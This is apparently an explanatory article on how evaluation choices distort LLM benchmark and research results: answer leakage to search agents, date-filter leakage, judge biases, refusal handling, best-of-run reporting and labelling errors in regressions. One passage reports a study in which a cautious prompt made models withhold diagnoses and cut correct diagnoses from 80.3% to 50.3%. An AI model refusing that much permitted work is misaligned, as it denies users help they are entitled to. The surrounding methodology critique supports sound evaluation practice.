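Some of Google's advantage may be illegitimate, because a web search can return a professional fact-checker's published verdict on the claim being tested. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, cite earlier work that found such leaked verdicts for most of the false claims in one web-based dataset.

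Pavlíček and colleagues also measured how the size of the collection affects accuracy. They used one model to check 293 claims, first against small sets of passages chosen using the datasets' annotations, then against full collections, including some 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. A fact-checker tested only on hand-picked evidence will look much better than it would in use. For AVeriTeC, the full collection also replaced annotators' written answers with raw web pages, so size alone may not explain the drop there.

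Their pipeline also had rules for how much support a verdict needed. For example, it accepted "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge had marked at least one passage as pointing the same way with confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise it changed the verdict to "not enough information". With the small stores, the pipeline wrongly gave that verdict on 34 claims, and in 33 of these cases the judge had all the necessary evidence. The judge itself abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, the rules overturned a definite verdict, and these errors could be mistaken for failures of search.

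The same problem arises when a source doesn't cover a topic. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) checked about 20,000 claims from encyclopedia articles written by language models. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56%, but the share shown to be false stayed below 2%. The rest could not be verified. Accuracy on the most obscure subjects is 56% if a researcher counts the unverifiable claims as errors, and above 96% if she excludes them.

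These effects can be larger than the differences a study sets out to measure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty et al., 2026) compared five methods of training models to make fewer false statements and found that the choice of evidence source changed the scores more than any of the methods did.

### Benchmark answers on the web

Many benchmarks are public, so a search agent can find the answer key. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA.

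The agents scored higher on the leaked HLE questions than on the rest, but those questions might also have been easier. Han and colleagues reran the leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because few questions leaked, the leak changes the total HLE score by at most half a point, which would matter only when comparing closely ranked models. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, so the size of the leak also depends on the search tool.

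A newer test found larger effects for some agents. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) ran five openly available agents on BrowseComp with and without rules that blocked dataset pages, code repositories and addresses containing benchmark names. Between 2.1% and 11.2% of the runs involved leaked material. Blocking it lowered total accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 points for three agents, by 2.7 for a fourth and by 5.1 for Agents-A1, which fell from 63.4% to 58.3%. Pang and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because the rules put their own model, at 61.6%, ahead of Agents-A1. Still, running the same questions both ways was the right design.

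Comparing scores on different questions gives weaker evidence. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% on six medical benchmarks. The 4% figure comes from a 149-question subset of HLE. It matches the gap between an agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no benchmark-related address turned up (20.8%), but those 77 may have been harder. The agent found the explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points.

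Wang and colleagues are more convincing on how to detect leaks. They also checked whether the page contained the question and its answer, because an address that contains a benchmark's name does not prove that the agent saw an answer. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse when such addresses appeared. In a similar check, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. Yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so a high leak rate need not mean a much higher score. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on the exam questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as PubMed. But its leak rate was 78% on a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts, so a list of permitted sites that prevents leaks on one benchmark can fail to prevent them on another.

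### Date limits in forecasting tests

Researchers often test forecasting systems on past events, because waiting for new ones takes months or years. They ask the model to forecast as of a past date and limit its search to documents from before then. Paleka, Goel and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) why this limit often fails. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and old articles carry sidebars with current news. The search engine also ranks old pages using later information. When the team searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

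Paleka and colleagues gave examples of the problem. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, set the search date limit to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

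| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

They measured the effect of leaks with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, the model scored 0.244 without any documents, 0.242 with leak-free pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked major information or the answer.

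The drop to 0.108 overstates the inflation in a typical test. El Lahib and colleagues chose those 93 questions because at least one page revealed the answer, and they gave the model only the leaking pages, whereas a real system would retrieve a mixture of leaking and other pages. The same model also did both the rating and the forecasting. But leaks are so common that a date filter alone cannot support a claim about forecasting skill.

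Deleting the leaking pages afterwards only partly solves the problem. Paleka and colleagues note that the original version of an updated page might have pointed to the wrong outcome, so deleting the page can remove a misleading clue that a forecaster would have faced at the time. Both papers favor searching a stored copy of the web from before the date. But if a current search engine ranks the stored pages, later knowledge can still affect which ones the model sees.

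### Inclusion criteria in literature reviews

In a systematic review, researchers collect all the studies on a question and decide from titles and abstracts which to read in full. Many now give this screening to an LLM, so the wording of an inclusion criterion becomes part of a prompt.

*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) describes how LLMs and people apply the same criteria differently. In one review on participation, the LLMs rejected several papers because their abstracts lacked words such as "contribution" or "participation", while human screeners kept them because the context made the subject clear. Researchers can write a more lenient rule, such as the one in the prompt for the screening tool in *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026), which tells the model to include a paper when in doubt. This means more reading but loses fewer relevant studies.

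A strict rule could also bias the review's conclusion. If authors tend to mention an outcome in the abstract only when they found an effect, a rule that requires the abstract to name the outcome will favour positive studies.

The evidence on how much wording matters is limited. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024) reports that performance varies by subject and improves with better prompts, and advises testing in each field before use. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) includes among its research questions whether refining the criteria improves LLM screening, which it calls uncharted. Finding out whether the lost papers change a review's conclusion would require running the whole review under both wordings, because even a good measure of screening accuracy would not show this.

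### Repairs and defensible alternatives

Blocking leaked answers corrects a flaw in the test, whereas Wikipedia and Google are both reasonable choices of source. Agents-A1 scored 63.4% on BrowseComp without blocking and 58.3% with it. The higher score is a worse estimate of its ability to find obscure facts, because it earned some of that score by finding the benchmark's answers. A researcher who runs many specifications should apply this kind of correction in all of them. Otherwise, the range of results will include a known error as if it were a reasonable difference of opinion. She can still report the uncorrected score separately to show how large the leak was.

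Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether to show the model five documents or ten, whether to check general claims against an encyclopedia or the web, and whether an official page outranks a newer report. These options belong in a set of equivalent specifications, as long as each suits the claims being checked. PubMed is a poor source for the political claims in LIAR, so low scores from a pipeline that uses it there don't show that the result is fragile.

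Whether a rule about sources corrects a flaw in an evaluation can depend on what the researchers want to claim. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may find human forecasts of the same event online and copy them. Researchers have to block those pages if they claim that the model can match human forecasters independently, but not if they are measuring how accurate a product's forecasts are for its users, provided the pages would have been available when the forecast was made.

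Blocking leaked answers still leaves a researcher some freedom, because she must decide how much to block. Excluding every code repository removes useful documents along with the leaked answers. When Han and colleagues limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, but the limit excluded legitimate new pages as well as copies of the answers. A researcher can treat several blocking rules as equivalent if she has checked that each one stops the leaks.

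### What a repeatable run must record

Readers cannot repeat a run if the paper says only "we used web search." The researcher needs to save every query, the date and time of each retrieval, the search tool and its settings, the ranked results, and the text the model received, because the web page may have changed a month later. She should also list the sources that her rules rejected, with the reason for each, so that readers can see whether a filter removed more than leaked answers.

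Another researcher can use the saved documents to repeat the judging on the same evidence, and can rerun the queries to see whether the result still holds after the web has changed. TiAb Review Plugin already logs the model, its parameters, the prompt version, the inclusion criteria and the time of each screening run. Commercial research agents are harder to audit because, according to Wang and colleagues, they return a summary and a list of URLs but not the full search history.

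Publishing full search logs can put benchmark questions and answers back on the web. Han and colleagues released their logs anyway, and asked for the removal of several of the copies their agents had found. They acknowledge that removing these copies may make their study harder to reproduce.

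## Grading the outputs and choosing which results to report

Once the models have replied, the researcher has to turn their replies into a number. She extracts an answer from each reply, decides what to do when there isn't one, grades the answers, combines the grades and chooses which runs to publish. She can change any of these steps without running the tested models again, unless the change involves retrying prompts that produced no answer.

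### Extracting an answer

Suppose the judge in the chatbot study writes "I would give this 8/10". A script that records the first number in the reply gets 8, and one that records the last gets 10. But if the judge writes "I first thought 6, but the refund details are right, so 8", the last number is the score. Telling the judge to end with a fixed line such as "Score: 8" avoids both mistakes, but a script that looks for that line fails if the judge doesn't follow the instruction or the reply is cut off early.

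With care, researchers can make unreadable judge replies rare. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) at first limited their judges to 300 tokens, which cut off some replies in a trial run. They raised the limit and repeated the trial before the main study, in which at most four of each judge's 10,000 replies were unreadable. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, 4.6% of replies were unreadable, and Zhang (2026) left them out of the main analysis.

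### Refusals, broken replies and retries

A model may refuse a question, run out of tokens or exceed the time limit. Suppose two models take a ten-question test. Model X gets six questions right and two wrong, and refuses the other two. Model Y answers all ten and gets seven right.

| Rule for refusals | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 6 of 10 = 60% | 70% |
| Drop them | 6 of 8 = 75% | 70% |
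| Retry until X answers, both right | 8 of 10 = 80% | 70% |
| Retry until X answers, one right | 7 of 10 = 70% | 70% |
| Retry until X answers, both wrong | 6 of 10 = 60% | 70% |

Model X can therefore score higher than, lower than or the same as Y, depending on how refusals are handled. Counting refusals as wrong measures how often a user gets a correct answer on the first attempt. Dropping them measures how accurate the model is when it answers. If X refuses the hardest questions, dropping them also gives X an easier test than Y gets. Retrying measures how often a user who keeps asking would get a correct answer.

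In a safety test, a refusal can count as a success. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested a prompt that tells models to withhold a diagnosis when a medical case lacks information. The main measure counted withholding as safe even when the case had enough information for a diagnosis. On 330 complete cases, the prompt cut correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3%, a drop that the safety score alone would not have shown.

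Ungraded answers are rarely a random sample. When physicians reviewed 90 answers for Afrasyab, 21 went ungraded because they were cut off or impossible to judge. Two LLM judges had both rated a disproportionate number of these unsafe, so leaving them out makes the remaining answers look safer than the full set.

### What published studies report

For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept, such as sentiment or ideology, in a total of 50 tasks. Only four of the 27 papers, covering six tasks, reported how they turned the model's text into a number or category. The methods they reported included automatic text matching, picking the most probable answer token and having people read the replies.

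Studies also varied in how they handled refusals. One discarded data that triggered a content filter, while another asked the model again until it gave a number. Either choice may be harmless, and one paper in the review showed that removing refusals did not change its overall results. But if a filter blocks some topics more than others, discarding the blocked data biases the sample. Readers can check for this only if the paper reports what was dropped.

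Most papers compared the LLM's measurements with some reference, usually human labels. But Desai and colleagues found no validation for eight tasks in six papers, and five of those tasks supplied data for a paper's main study. Some comparisons used few labels, such as one that covered 50 of 68,000 posts. For 29 tasks, the researchers never defined the concept beyond a word or short phrase, so the results depended on how the model interpreted a term like "offensive". Some researchers may have made checks they didn't report, but the review couldn't count these and readers can't evaluate them.

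### Biases of human and LLM graders

An answer key is enough for multiple-choice questions and most mathematics. Open-ended answers need a human grader or an LLM judge.

Researchers who use human graders also have to decide whether to exclude any ratings. One of Afrasyab's three physicians called 5.8% of the answers in one set unsafe, then 87.8% in another, and gave nearly identical reasons for most of the unsafe ratings in the second set. Afrasyab excluded that physician's ratings of the second set. This was sensible, but a researcher who disliked a grader's verdicts could find similar reasons to drop them.

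The best-known bias in LLM judges is position bias, a preference for an answer because it comes first or second. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave seven LLM judges pairs of answers and changed one feature at a time. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt twice, to allow for ordinary inconsistency. After this correction, swapping the two answers changed 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges, but at most 6 for the five judges from 2026.

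Older open-weight judges can be much more sensitive to answer order. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families and found that 55.4% of their verdicts named a different winner when the order of the answers changed. A judge choosing at random would switch half the time, so random choice alone cannot explain that figure.

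Researchers usually deal with position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict. This stops either answer from gaining by its position, but it discards any real preference the judge had in those cases. The researcher also has to decide how to score ties. In Han and Kim's study, between 12% and 22% of each judge's comparisons were ties.

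Answer length also affects how judges grade, but the direction varies by judge. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five 2026 judges marked down a better answer when it was padded. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. A length correction that improves one judge's scores could therefore make another's worse.

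The 2026 judges were no better than the older ones at ignoring an emotional tone or an invented citation. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, because rewriting an answer in an angry or sad tone can also make it less clear, and a false citation is a good reason to trust an answer less.

A new type of judge, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges, but all eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias. Because they are cheap, a researcher can easily run several and keep the most convenient verdicts.

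### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may also favour answers from models of its own family. This is harder to measure, since a judge from a strong family could prefer that family's answers because they are better.

A judge's bias toward its own model family should be measured by comparing different judges' support for the same answers. Comparing one judge's support for different families' answers can mislead, because the answers differ in quality. In the data from Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased because it gave Qwen answers 62.0% support and the other families' answers 46.0% on average. The Yi judge looks fair because it gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. But Yi's answers were the weakest overall, and the judges from the other three families gave them only 42.1%. By the same-answer comparison, the Yi and Qwen judges each favoured their own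 family by 7.6 points, the Llama judge by 3.4 and the Gemma judge by 8.4.

Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth model family, Falcon, whose judge declared a tie in 88.5% of cases. They had set the exclusion criteria before calculating any family's preference, and they published the five-family results as a check. This approach is much better than deciding whether to exclude Falcon after seeing its result.

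### What happens when the judge changes

Han and Kim tested whether changing the judge changes a ranking. They took 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Five LLM judges compared the same answers, and Han and Kim ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts. The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of systems each judge put in the opposite order from the human voters. The last column shows how much more or less support each judge gave to its own company's systems than the voters did.

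| Judge | Pairs in the opposite order | Own company's systems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | +15.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | +10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | +7.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | −7.4 |

GPT-6 Luna's ranking was not far from a random order, which would reverse 18 pairs on average. It also favoured Anthropic's systems by 24.5 points, so researchers can't avoid this kind of bias just by choosing a judge from a company that isn't in the comparison. But Han and Kim ran Luna with reasoning turned off, and it might have done better with reasoning on.

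The human votes are also an imperfect standard. Each comparison had only one voter, who may have preferred a well-presented answer to a correct one. The larger Claude judges may match the voters less closely because they are stricter about accuracy, but the study did not test this. Han and Kim cite the Arena team's analysis of newer comparisons, in which the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve LLM judges chose the same answer.

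A researcher without human votes might repeat the comparison with a second judge. Among 23 pairs of systems with a clear human winner, Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the right system in 22. Both got the same pair wrong, so comparing their answers would not have caught the error. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was wrong on half of them. Requiring another judge to agree removed most of Luna's errors, but left only 8 of the 23 pairs with a conclusion. A second judge can help reveal that the first is unreliable, but agreement between two judges does not show that either is right.

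Other comparisons found smaller changes that still matter. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that changing the judge reversed the order of 8 to 13 of the 45 model pairs, mostly in the middle of the ranking. It also checked 15 claims that one model beats another. Twelve held in all ten reruns with the main judge, and eight held in every rerun with every judge. This test is strict, since a claim fails after a single reversal. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), two alternative judges changed the absolute scores more than they changed the main ranking of 11 models.

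Absolute scores matter most in safety work, where a reader wants to know how often a model is dangerous. In Afrasyab's study, four models each answered 300 medical questions with and without the cautious prompt. The prompt reduced unsafe overconfident answers by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano, the main judge, graded them, but by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. In a smaller test with contradictory evidence, the prompt appeared to make Gemini 3.5 Flash less safe under the first judge and safer under the second.

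GPT-5.4-nano, the main judge, had a lower threshold than Claude for rating an answer unsafe. Of the 3,534 answers that both graded, GPT-5.4-nano alone rated 1,147 unsafe and Claude alone rated 15 unsafe. The two physicians whose ratings Afrasyab kept agreed with Claude's grade on all 46 disputed answers they could judge. This suggests that GPT-5.4-nano overstated the absolute rates of unsafe answers, although the physicians reviewed only a small sample. The prompt reduced unsafe answers overall according to both judges.

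The rubric, the written criteria that a judge applies, can affect results as much as the choice of judge. In Zhang's study, one model's measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 wordings of the same rubric. The judge may also fail to apply the researcher's definition. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* and found that the judges seldom changed their verdicts to fit a definition of safety that differed from their default.

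### Combining the grades

Even when the grades are fixed, the choice of metric can determine which system wins. Suppose that in the chatbot study, system B scores one point higher than A on 120 questions, three points lower on 50, and the same on 30. B wins more questions, but its average score is 0.15 points lower. The researcher could reasonably report either result, depending on whether she cares more about frequent small improvements or occasional bad answers.

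Weighting raises a similar problem. On a benchmark with 300 easy questions and 100 hard ones, model X might get 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones right, while model Y gets 80% and 60%. X leads 77.5% to 75% if every question counts equally, but Y leads 70% to 65% if the easy and hard groups count equally.

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight language models to list the parts of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions. Each model did this several times per prompt, and Sarkar ranked the models by consistency, measured by how much each model's own lists overlapped. Sarkar then audited the analysis and found four small technical decisions that could change a result.

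The first decision was which results should take precedence when a combination of model and prompt had been tested in more than one round. Preferring the round with the larger budget gave identical lists in 27.6% of combinations, while preferring the earliest round gave 20.5%. The choice changed the figures for four of the eight models and the ranks of three. Sarkar had originally applied one of these rules without recording it.

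Another decision was whether to treat a tolerance of 0.05 as relative or absolute. Sarkar wanted to know how many runs it took for the average number of listed parts to settle. The documentation described the tolerance as 5% of the average, but the code used an absolute difference of 0.05 parts. On the same stored outputs, 80 of 98 combinations settled before the last run with the relative tolerance, and 50 did with the absolute one. The test for settling was also flawed because it compared the average so far with the average over all the runs. The two are identical after the last run, so every combination passed by then, and the analysis could never report that one had failed to settle.

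The remaining case was a timeout, which affects which outputs a researcher has to grade. Sarkar's software timed out after 60 seconds and logged a connection failure. In an earlier version of the study, Sarkar had concluded that models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible, but withdrew this finding because the timeout may have caused the failures. A follow-up test showed that token limits can also cause failures. Eight of 11 models failed to produce valid output with a limit of 1,500 tokens, and all eight succeeded with 8,000. Sarkar could not confirm what had caused the original failures because the provider had since stopped offering the models.

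Some findings were robust. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of Sarkar's resamples of the prompts. The top two models, however, each kept their places in only 68%. One specialised study can't show how common such problems are. Sarkar could measure the effects of the precedence rule and the tolerance only because the study's raw outputs had been kept. A reader who saw only the final table would have had no reason to suspect these effects.

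### Reporting the best of several runs

The last choice is which result to publish. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model that are all equally good, and chance moves each version's score on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the company tests all ten and reports the highest score, that score will probably be well above the models' true level. If the chance variation follows a normal distribution and is independent between versions, the expected best of K scores is

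E(best of K) = μ + c_K σ

where μ is the true level, σ is the standard deviation, and c_K is the expected largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Versions tested (K) | c_K | Expected gain when σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 points |

The company could therefore announce a 2.3-point improvement that would probably disappear on a fresh test. In practice, versions also differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, observed scores have a standard deviation of about 2.1. On average, the best of ten versions then scores 3.3 points above the mean, and half of that advantage is real.

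Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies were choosing which of their Chatbot Arena scores to publish. The site let them test unreleased models privately and did not require them to publish the results. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. Several members of the research team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

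Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage but gave inconsistent figures for its size, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread in scores that the researchers had chosen themselves. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Under the formula above, chance alone would give the best of 50 equally good variants a similar advantage, about 14 points, if each had 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents.

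Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model to LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a company that can publish the higher score benefits from this noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, picking the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and some of that gap may have been a real difference in quality.

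LMArena defends private testing as a way for companies to find their best model, and says that any provider may use it. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab that did so in the period they studied, and suspected that only some providers knew it was possible. Choosing the best variant is a sensible way to develop a product, but it makes the ranking unfair when one company's best of 27 attempts competes with another's only attempt. In its first public reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

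LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. If the final score relies on the new votes, this deals with the luck in the original score, because the new votes arrive after the company has chosen which model to release. Readers still wouldn't learn how many variants the company tried, or whether it picked the one that best suited Arena voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to about three variants at a time.

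## When model-generated labels feed a statistical test

A leaderboard score is a final result, but social scientists more often use an LLM for an intermediate step. The model labels thousands of speeches or posts, for example as hostile or not hostile, and the researchers then test whether one group of authors is more hostile than another. They usually run a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome varies with other variables. Errors in the labels can make the regression show a false difference between the groups, hide a real one or reverse its direction.

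### How labelling errors bias a regression

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts by members of party A and 1,000 by members of party B, and 20% of each party's posts are hostile. Her LLM catches 90% of the hostile posts from both parties. It also wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless posts and 10% of B's, because B's members use more sarcasm. The share of posts that it labels hostile is

measured share = s × h + f × (1 − h)

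where h is the true share of hostile posts, s is the share of those that the LLM catches, and f is the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. This gives 22% for A and 26% for B. The LLM is right about 92% of the posts, but it has created a four-point difference between two equally hostile parties, and the difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04). With 5,000 posts per party, the p-value would fall below 0.00001. A larger sample reduces chance error but leaves this bias in place, so it makes the researcher more certain of a false result.

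Errors do less damage when the LLM makes them equally often in both groups. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by the share of hostile posts the LLM catches minus the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. If it catches 90% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, explain that only unsystematic errors in the simplest regressions always shrink estimates, although many researchers believe that all labelling errors do. With several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression (the usual type for yes-or-no outcomes), even unsystematic errors can exaggerate an effect. Errors that vary with an explanatory variable can bias the estimate in any direction.

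They demonstrate the problem with 448,000 comments from news sites, which people had already rated for toxicity. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when the writer disclosed their race or ethnicity. A regression on Perspective's labels showed a small negative relationship between likes and toxicity that did not appear with the human labels. Perspective is an older kind of classifier, but an LLM's labeling errors can bias a regression in the same way.

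An accuracy figure does not reveal this bias, because it does not show where the errors fall. Of 48 studies that TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for labelling errors. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 40% of simulations, when they should contain it in 95%.

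### Risk and feasibility

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, introduced the term LLM hacking and measured how often it happens. They write θ* for the correct conclusion, Φ for the set of reasonable configurations, and θ̂(φ) for the conclusion that a researcher reaches with one configuration φ. They then define three quantities:

- LLM hacking: L(φ) = 1 if θ̂(φ) differs from θ*, and 0 otherwise
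- LLM hacking risk: the average of L(φ) over all configurations in Φ
- feasibility of a particular wrong conclusion: 1 if at least one configuration in Φ produces it, and 0 otherwise

If 3 of 90 reasonable configurations turn a null result into a significant one, an honest researcher who picks one at random has about a 3% risk of a false positive. A false positive is still feasible, because a researcher could try all 90 and report the one she likes.

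Baumann and colleagues treat LLM hacking as different from p-hacking because it changes the labels before the analysis begins. Dallas Card disagrees in *Language Model Hacking*, a commentary on their work. Card considers the texts to be the data and labelling them to be part of the analysis, which makes LLM hacking a special case of p-hacking. On either view, a researcher can do both in one study, first choosing a prompt and then choosing a test.

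To measure the risk, Baumann and colleagues took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets. In one task, the labeller decides whether a tweet presents content moderation as a problem; in another, whether a sentence from a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o, labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

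The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one of two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran one logistic regression with the human labels and another for each LLM configuration, 1.4 million in all. They counted an LLM result as an error if it disagreed with the human-label result on whether a difference was significant or on its direction.

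### Results for single configurations

The table shows results for some of the models. The false-positive rate covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover those for which they did. The overall risk is half the sum of these three error rates. The last column shows the average gap between the estimated difference and the human-label difference when both were significant and had the same sign.

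| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Error in effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | – |

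A researcher who always reported "no difference" without looking at the texts would have an overall risk of 50%, because of how that risk is calculated. Llama 3.2 1B does no better. GPT-4o does better, but about three in ten of its conclusions still differ from those based on human labels.

The false-positive rate is more worrying, at between 26% and 33% for all 18 models. A researcher who picks one configuration, runs one test and reports it honestly therefore has at least five times the 5% error rate she expects. Even 5% is too lenient a benchmark, because a perfect labeller would produce the same regression as the human labels and so have a rate of zero. LLM labels do worse than random labels, which have a rate of 8%, because LLM errors often differ between the two groups.

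The risk also depends heavily on the task. It was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology. More accurate labelling helps but doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a labeller finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. On one task, they found configurations with an F1 score of 93% that led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

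### Results for a researcher who searches

A researcher who can choose among all the configurations has far more freedom. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one configuration produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference. Among the hypotheses with a significant difference, at least one configuration hid the effect for 98.1% and at least one reversed its sign for 68.3%. With only the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 69.7% and hidden effects for 68.1%.

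These percentages are weaker evidence about LLMs than they seem, because a search this large nearly always succeeds by chance. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 configurations. If each gave an independent test at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^90, or 99%. For seven models and 35 configurations, it would be 83%. Both figures are higher than those Baumann and colleagues observed. The real tests were correlated, so chance alone would have produced fewer false positives than these figures suggest. Still, the feasibility rates cannot separate biased labels from luck, whereas the error rates for single configurations involve no search.

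The correct conclusion was also feasible for 99.2% of the hypotheses without a significant difference and 96.2% of those with one. So for most hypotheses, a researcher could have published either the correct or the incorrect conclusion using a model and prompt that a referee would accept.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

The human-label regression is itself an estimate from a sample. "No effect" in this study means that the result from the human labels was not statistically significant, and Card points out that almost any two groups of texts differ at least slightly. A p-value of 0.04 from the LLM labels and 0.06 from the human labels also counts as an error, though the results are nearly the same. Unsurprisingly, the error rate was highest, at close to 70%, when the p-value was near 0.05, which Card attributes more to the use of a threshold than to language models.

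Baumann and colleagues tested whether the LLM estimate and the human-label estimate differed by more than chance would explain. The estimates differed this much in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model, so at least a third of the errors could be small disagreements on either side of the significance threshold. The team also recalculated the risk of a wrong conclusion after replacing each yes-or-no reference result with an estimated probability that the effect exists. The overall risk barely changed, but GPT-4o's false-positive rate rose by about 12 points and missed effects became less common. This method assumes that many of the effects are exactly zero, which Card doubts.

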